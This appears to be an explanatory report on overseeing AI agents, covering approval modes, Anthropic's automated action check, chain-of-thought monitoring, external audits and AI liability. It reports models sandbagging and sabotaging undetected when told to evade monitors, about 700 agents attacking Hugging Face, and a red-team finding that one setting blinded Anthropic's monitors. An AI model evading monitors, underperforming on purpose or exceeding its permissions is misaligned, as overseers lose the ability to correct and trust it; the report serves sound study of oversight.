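A person can also watch the agent's actions as they happen, often alongside its written reasoning, and step in when something looks wrong. This requires her attention for as long as the agent runs, which cancels out much of the time the agent saves. This method fails when her mind wanders or when the agent works faster than she can read.

Anthropic's usage data from late 2025 and early 2026 show people moving towards this kind of supervision. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic infers that experienced users still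 oversee the agent, but do so by intervening when it matters instead of approving actions in advance.

This is plausible, but the data cannot show whether the interruptions came at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Across Anthropic's business customers, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

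Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses help a user who isn't watching, but they depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty, so a model that has confidently misunderstood the task will carry on without asking.

### Stopping an agent in a safe state

A person can interrupt an agent only if engineers have built a way to do it. The stop mechanism has to run outside the agent's reasoning, for example in the operating system, so that the agent cannot disable it. The operator may see an alarm and have to decide quickly, with little idea of what the agent was doing.

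If an operator stops an agent that has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database, neither database is complete. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems can halt in a safe state, which here means that the operator must be able to finish the move or reverse it. Google Cloud has suggested grouping an agent's actions so that people can undo each group as a unit. IBM has proposed graded responses, from slowing the agent down and cutting off its access to sensitive resources to shutting it down permanently. These measures take engineering work and cannot reverse a payment or recall an email that the agent has already sent.

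### Reviewing the work afterwards

Reviewing finished work is less tiring than approving each step. The reviewer sees all the changes at once, perhaps with a summary and a log, and can judge how they fit together. This works well in programming, where developers can usually restore an earlier version.

Later review can also reveal patterns that no single action would. In the example from Baum and colleagues, the correspondence agent has a good reason for every meeting it declines, such as a full slot. Over a week, however, most of the declined requests come from students, who tend to ask at short notice. The research leader considers mentoring central to her job and would never have chosen to turn away mostly students.

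Reviewing an agent's actions afterward comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. The agent's summary may also differ from what it did, so somebody has to compare the two at least occasionally. The volume of records can be enormous. Anthropic, for example, had to use AI to search 481 million transcripts for past incidents.

### When several agents work together

An AI agent often divides a task among sub-agents. Each sub-agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's request would normally appear, so a task that no person wanted can look fully authorised. Claude Code's automated check therefore examines the work when one agent hands it to another and again when the results come back.

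Agents are harder to supervise when they belong to different organisations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings. In the first, one company runs all the agents and can change or stop any of them. In the second, several companies' agents interact under agreed rules, as in an online marketplace, and each company controls only its own. In the third, agents interact on the open internet, where there is no central authority. A manufacturer that halts its purchasing agent, for example, cannot halt the suppliers' agents that are already acting on the order.

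Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can overwhelm oversight faster than people can intervene. Their report provides a framework for analysing such failures but does not measure how often they occur.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues see problems with oversight beyond badly designed screens. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, so the operator is out of practice when handling the rare failures that most require an expert. An agent's user must also pursue her own goal while supervising the agent, and follow a long, fast record of its actions.

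Training could make this worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of a good output. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training on those approvals would produce more such summaries, and later users would check even less. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop, but they do not show that it has occurred in a deployed agent.

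This argument combines two effects, fatigue within a session and a lasting loss of skill. The decline from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports the first, which a break might cure. The second is less certain, because the colonoscopy studies had conflicting results and experienced Claude Code users interrupted their agents more often than less experienced users did.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both. Users could record their own view before seeing the agent's, review related actions in one batch, and regularly do the task without AI. Employers could plant known errors, enforce breaks, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. Breaks and planted errors work even when the reviewer's judgement has slipped. Tracking how quickly people approve actions would also help, but it is a form of workplace surveillance.

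One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action within a plan still in progress. The difference is real, but the usage data suggest that people do adapt to some extent. Another objection is that better-aligned models (those that more reliably do what people intend) will make oversight unnecessary. Such models should make fewer dangerous mistakes, but any that remain will be harder for a person to catch because they are rarer.

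### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the human work to before and after the agent acts. The person in charge first writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when no rule applies, and when it must hand back control. The agent then works within this agenda, and afterwards she compares what it did with what she wrote and revises the agenda for the next round.

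In her first agenda, the research leader might tell the agent to protect her writing time and keep unpublished work confidential. After a week she notices that the agent has been turning students away, so she adds that supervision takes priority over interviews and requires the agent to ask her before refusing the same student a second time. She does not have to foresee everything at the start as long as she keeps reading the records.

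Baum and colleagues claim that their proposal is compatible with Article 14. They match the proposal's features to four of the five abilities that the article requires overseers of high-risk systems to have.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Matching feature of the proposal |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | People can compare the agent's conduct with the agenda |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | None given |
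| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The agenda states reasons, not just fixed rules |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse an output | People can revise the agenda, and set triggers return control to them |
| (e) Intervene or halt safely | Same as (d) |

The proposal fits monitoring well but is weaker for the last two abilities. Revising next week's agenda does not reverse an email the agent sent today. Only the triggers and a working stop mechanism can give a person control in time, so the proposal still relies on ordinary oversight at the critical moment, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge. The gap at (b) also matters because someone who reads a week of apparently sensible decisions may start to skim.

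The deployer would probably have to write the agenda under Article 26, while the provider would have to build an agent that can follow it. Courts may have to decide whether writing a detailed agenda modifies the system so much that the deployer takes on the provider's duties. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so it would apply to an agent that screens job applicants but usually not to one that answers mail.

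Baum and colleagues warn that an agenda and a schedule of inspections can turn into "oversight theatre", with complete paperwork but no influence on the agent. They think today's agents probably do not meet the technical conditions for their proposal. They conclude that organisations should postpone using a high-risk agent where effective oversight of it depends on those conditions.

### Using AI to oversee AI

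Most companies have instead given part of the supervision to a second AI system. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for many Claude Code users, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The check reviews each action before the agent carries it out, except for clearly safe ones such as reading a file. It blocks actions that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for, and the agent then looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

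The check has two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower model reconsiders only what the filter flagged. Anthropic published these error rates for an early version.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond the user's wishes missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

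The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 52 cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had consented to.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

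Automated checks avoid human fatigue, but they cannot take over responsibility. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to natural persons, so automated checks can only assist them. Baum and colleagues argue that a person who delegates work to an agent morally owes an explanation to anyone the agent harms, even if she did nothing wrong, and that the provider may owe one as well. Automation also gives the provider more influence, because the provider writes the default rules on what counts as dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

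### Why the agent's written reasoning matters

Anthropic's check ignores the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue its way to approval. As a result, it may also miss a harmful plan whose steps each look innocent. Other monitors therefore read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers tested how much reading a model's reasoning helps monitors detect misbehaviour. They scored each monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it caught by the share of acceptable behaviour it cleared. A monitor that caught 80% and cleared 90% would score 0.72, and one that guessed at random would score 0.25. Monitors that read only the reasoning did significantly better than those that saw only actions and final answers.

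Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work.

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The model needs to write down its reasoning for complex tasks | It does the work internally |
| People can read the text | The text drifts into a private shorthand |
| The text is faithful to the real computation | It justifies an answer the model had already reached, or hides information in its wording |
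| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or cooperates with the agent |
| Reading the text adds something to watching actions | The text says too little |

Researchers can test the faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning by planting a hint, as Turpin and colleagues did, and checking whether the hint appears in the reasoning. They can also alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or reword it without changing its meaning. If rewording lowers performance, that would suggest the exact wording contained hidden information.

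Recent models have made such monitoring harder. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that models struggled to control their written reasoning even when told that someone was monitoring it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. However, its standard evaluations also show a decrease in monitorability, according to the system card passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*.

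OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging if the flags were based on Astra's actions, but if they were based partly on its written reasoning, some of the drop could mean only that the reasoning contained less to flag.

The cause is not entirely clear. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), the company acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but says it did not intend this.

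Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models but still "legible, informative". Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its reasoning slightly better than an earlier version. In its audits, Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models.

These reports are hard to compare because each company uses its own tests. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three companies discloses evidence on all five conditions, although at least one has reported on each condition. They recommend giving qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning and to relevant details of how the model is built. Companies have some reason to be cautious, since competitors could train their own models on the reasoning, and it sometimes contains dangerous information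 that the final answer leaves out.

Disclosure may not be enough to stop the decline, because OpenAI reported Astra's weaknesses and released it anyway. OpenAI did add monitoring wherever customers use Astra with tools. Monitoring also only helps when it is switched on. OpenAI has said its system for reading agents' reasoning would probably have caught the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but the system was not running at the time.

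Developers could try to keep the reasoning honest through training, but a model penalised for writing about bad intentions may learn to leave them out and misbehave anyway. OpenAI is therefore also considering activation monitoring, which looks for warning signs in a model's internal calculations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Checks on actions, like Anthropic's, would still work if the reasoning became unreadable, but they would miss harmful plans whose individual steps look innocent.

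## Audits and outside evaluators

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each choose their own tests of how well people can monitor their models, so outsiders mostly have to take the results on trust. In an audit, someone outside the company checks its claims. The law does not always require an audit. In the EU, for example, most providers of high-risk systems may carry out their own conformity assessment.

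### What an audit needs

An auditor first needs a criterion, a rule or claim to compare the facts with. "Is this hiring tool fair?" is too vague, but "does it shortlist women at least 80% as often as men?" is specific enough. Much of what people call auditing in AI is evaluation, which means measuring what a model does without judging whether that is good enough.

An auditor needs access to the facts, the competence to interpret them, and enough independence that she won't lose future work over an unfavourable result. She has to report to somebody besides the company's management, and somebody must be obliged to act on the report, or the company can ignore it.

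### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has enforced an audit requirement, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The auditor must not have worked on the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but does not need a licence.

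The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate among the groups being compared.

| | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, group A | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women, group A | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Men, group B | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
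| Women, group B | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |

Women overall have a selection rate of 25% and men 30%, a ratio of 0.83. Comparing group B with group A gives the same ratio. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule, and only the combined categories show how low the selection rate is for women in group B. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the 0.67 and keep using the tool. The audit also leaves out age and disability, and it does not test whether the tool picks good employees.

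For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the published results of 391 employers. The students found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The others did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools, and the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do that, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

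Nearly all the posted audits had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have had little bias, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 also had good reason not to post its audit. The figure could help a rejected applicant sue, while the fine for a violation is at most $1,500 (though each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation).

The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and received two between July 2023 and June 2025, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. Applicants who don't know that software screened them are unlikely to complain, and the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls on the subject. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Enforcement was therefore the weakest part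 of the scheme, since hardly anyone was checking whether the required audits existed.

### What different levels of access can establish

A bias auditor can do the calculations from a spreadsheet of applicants and results. Evaluators of the most capable AI models may need to see much more, and companies have given them different levels of access.

| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What she cannot |
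|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | What it does in her tests | How it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or how the company uses it |
| Reading internal documents and questioning staff | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion | Whether the company left evidence out |
| Examining the model's internals and training records | Whether worrying behaviour appeared during training, and perhaps why | Whether the company's safeguards would catch it |
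| Working inside the company | Whether monitors and permissions work in practice | What lies outside the agreed scope, or changes after she leaves |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators have only queried models over the internet. Such queries can show that a model can write a working cyberattack, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, because the result also depends on the software around the model. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has pointed out that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

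The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. For related reviews, METR received five passages missing from a public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An evaluator with this kind of access can find bad inferences in a company's argument but still relies on the company to provide the right documents.

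Training records can reveal behaviour that is no longer visible in the finished model. Charnock and colleagues cite research on o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. During one stage of training, the share of cases in which o3 wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator who sees only the finished model cannot observe this rise.

The case for having evaluators work inside the company rests partly on a small pilot. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the software misclassify agents' activity, which made the monitors much less likely to examine it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another bug had left some sub-agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it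 within 24 hours. The pilot shows that an insider can find flaws an outsider would probably miss, but it does not establish how many flaws remained.

### What the law requires for the most capable models

Signatories to the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or if they search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a lot while few organisations can do the work. The commitment concerns tests of the model, so a company could meet it without letting anyone inspect how its staff use and monitor it.

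Illinois's SB 315 comes closer to requiring an audit in the strict sense. Large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to check whether they comply with the law, including its rules on their safety frameworks. This gives the auditor a clear criterion, although the developer wrote much of it.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic went beyond these requirements in October 2026 by giving METR what it calls employee-like access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that outsiders with deep access can report on safety information that the company cannot publish.

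Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and decides which passages fall into them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gives the first results, reports that METR could publish its main conclusions on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

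METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence. This is better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR has no product whose sales would benefit from a favorable result.

METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's published report would have had trouble reaching that view.

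### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September 2026. On 16 November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. All four publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic, and each organisation has its own task.

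| Evaluator | Task | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
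| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because those models may be a company's most capable. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like" (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

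Under an unusual restriction, Apollo Research cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from a junior engineer's mistaken remark but also gives the company some control over awkward testimony. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

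Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo may now be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. If so, Apollo's right to explain its own limits, which it had insisted on, may be the most useful term in the agreement.

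### Who pays, and what follows a bad finding

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic, by contrast, pays one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming agent. A critical report could therefore put two business relationships at risk. Anthropic itself says pooled or government money would be better, but that neither exists yet.

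Critical audit findings have mostly led to discussion and voluntary fixes. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since. It published its original review alongside an updated one covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. The process corrected the report's argument, but no rule required Anthropic to change the model.

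Transluce has a more formal way to escalate disputes about access or redactions. It can take them to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend going further. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and the company would publish which recommendations it accepts. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body. They admit that companies may be reluctant to accept government involvement while the assessments are voluntary.

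### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

Outside evaluators can also investigate after an incident. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face over six days, after using an unauthorised message board. OpenAI asked the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR took no payment from OpenAI for this work, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

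Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's account. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked only about the period from 7 to 13 July, though Redwood Research's report of the same title (2026) gives the scope as 26 June to 13 July.

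The investigators read transcripts, asked how OpenAI had compiled the data, and obtained a fuller set when the first proved limited. From these they could establish how many agents took part, how the agents coordinated and what they seemed to be trying to do. This improved on early accounts, which had suggested that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

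The evaluators could not query the model involved, so they could not rerun the situation to find out what would have changed its behavior. They also lacked direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and had so much material that they had to leave substantial analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from cases noted in the report.

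OpenAI itself investigated why its safeguards had failed, and it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The METR inquiry therefore gives an independent account of the agents, but not of the company's decisions. California's suit against OpenAI depends largely on those decisions. A court can compel evidence that an invited evaluator has to request.

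The incident also exposes a weakness in testing only before release. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. An evaluator who waited for the finished product would not have seen it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the case to argue that evaluators need access throughout development. Apollo does this work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound.

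### Whether to license auditors

Most of these evaluators need no licence, and the companies choose them. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings and possibly accreditation of auditors. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. The original version would also have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm.

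The state could refuse licences to incompetent firms and to those that sell a company both its software and its audit, and could revoke the licence of an auditor who signs off on work she hasn't examined. Licensing seems feasible for audits of hiring tools, because the calculations are simple and many firms can do them. It is harder for frontier models, because few people have the expertise, many of them know staff at the companies they would assess, and strict rules on such ties could leave almost nobody eligible. Charnock and colleagues prefer disclosure of conflicts, staff rotation and waiting periods before evaluators may join a company they have assessed.

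Critics worry that an audit can make a company look supervised when it isn't. In 2021 the hiring-software company HireVue announced that an outside audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias, but the audit had covered only one use of its products. Gyges (2026) makes a similar complaint about embedded evaluation in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges such ties.

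Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners is too generous, because a bank cannot send its examiner away. Gyges is less convincing when he suggests that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR has found real flaws in Anthropic's monitoring and publicly disputed the company's conclusions, which it probably would not have done if its only role were to help Anthropic avoid scrutiny.

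Environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence on a related problem outside AI. Factories there had to hire auditors the regulator had approved, and the auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, whose readings other inspectors sometimes rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. This suggests that requiring approval achieves little while the company under audit picks and pays the auditor. However, the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, and measuring pollution is easier than judging whether a model is deceptive.

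Governments could start by funding evaluators from a levy on developers and assigning them to companies. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A levy alone would not give evaluators access, so a law would also have to require developers to grant it and respond to the evaluators' findings.

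## Who answers when an AI system causes harm

When an AI system harms someone, there are often several parties who might be responsible. Suppose an insulin pump gives a patient far too much insulin overnight and she ends up in intensive care. One company built the pump, another trained the model that predicts her blood sugar, a hospital chose the settings, and a nurse dismissed an alarm. Each can plausibly blame the others, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in 1980. To win compensation, the patient must usually prove that somebody was careless or that the pump was defective, and that this caused her injury, even though most of the evidence is on computers she can't access.

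### Whether AI leaves a responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody to blame. He starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, which requires understanding it well enough to predict its behaviour. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so its maker cannot predict what it will do, and its user never programmed it. Blaming either would therefore be unjust. Society must then give up such machines or accept harm for which nobody is responsible.

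Most current models stop learning once they are released, but the argument still applies because their makers cannot predict everything they will do. In reply, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to answer for whatever a military robot does, even without directing it. Companies that follow the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice do something similar when they name risk owners. Guidance published by the European Commission links naming risk owners to good practice in other safety-critical industries.

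Matthias's argument is fairly convincing about blame for a particular output, but less so about compensation, because the law has long made people pay for harm that was not their fault, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. And even if nobody can predict what a machine will do, somebody controls the decision to release it.

### Which claims a victim can bring

The patient, a rejected job applicant and a misinformed customer would each rely on different law.

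| Route | What someone must prove | Harm covered | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the harm | Mainly injury and property damage; lost money in narrower cases | Whoever was careless |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the harm | Injury, private property and private data | Usually the manufacturer |
| Discrimination law | Unequal treatment or effect | Lost opportunities and, in some countries, hurt feelings | Employer or service provider, perhaps the software vendor |
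| Data protection law | A breach of the GDPR that caused the harm | Financial loss and distress | Organisation that processed the data |
| Regulatory fine | A breach of the AI Act | None needed | Provider or deployer, but not to the victim |

A regulator can fine a company under Article 99 of the AI Act without waiting for anyone to sue, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain under Article 85. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, 15 million or 3% for most other listed breaches, and 7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority misleading information. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. For most other listed breaches, the maximum is therefore 60 million euros for a company with a turnover of 2 billion and 120,000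 euros for a start-up with a turnover of 4 million.

When setting a fine, authorities consider how much damage people suffered, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, and whether it reported the breach itself. Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, but only for intentional or negligent breaches.

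The list of breaches that carry the 3% maximum fine omits the deployer's fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) and the right to an explanation (Article 86). Penalties for breaching these depend on national law, so a bank that refuses to explain a decision could face very different fines in different countries. The victim gets none of the money from a fine, though an authority's findings may help her lawsuit.

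Data protection law covers harm that product liability leaves out. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, someone harmed by a breach can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and the organisation avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. In a 2023 case, Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies, and a man upset by its guess about him asked for 1,000 euros. The CJEU held that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. A loan applicant refused by an unlawful automated decision could claim under the same article, but she would have to show what harm the refusal caused her, and the compensation may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

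### Negligence and the Air Canada chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, which the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

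In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer reasonable care to make its information accurate, and it had not shown that it took that care. Moffatt had relied on the chatbot's answer and paid more as a result. The tribunal said the airline had suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the idea. It also asked why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

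Moffatt received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and the error was easy to show because anyone could compare the answer on the screen with the policy. The patient with the insulin pump would have to show what a careful manufacturer would have done differently, and engineers may disagree about that.

### Discrimination law and the Workday case

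*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, concerns whether a software vendor can be held liable for discrimination when its customers do the hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. In 2023, he sued Workday instead of the employers.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent. She reasoned that if employers had handed over a traditional part of hiring, such as screening out candidates, the law should treat the company doing that job much as it would treat a person. She assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, so the ruling does not establish that the software discriminated. In June 2026, she also refused to dismiss claims under California law because she considered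 Workday's headquarters in the state a sufficient basis for them, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case against Workday. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November, Workday asked the judge to split up that group and to refuse the applicants' request for further nationwide classes. The company says these classes could include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also argues that the case concerns three different features, built by two companies, that each customer switches on and configures for itself.

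On 9 March 2027, the judge will hear Workday's request to split the age group (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). If the request succeeds, each applicant will have to sue separately. That could end most of the claims in practice, because each applicant would need evidence that an employer had the feature switched on when it rejected her, and only Workday and the employer are likely to have that evidence.

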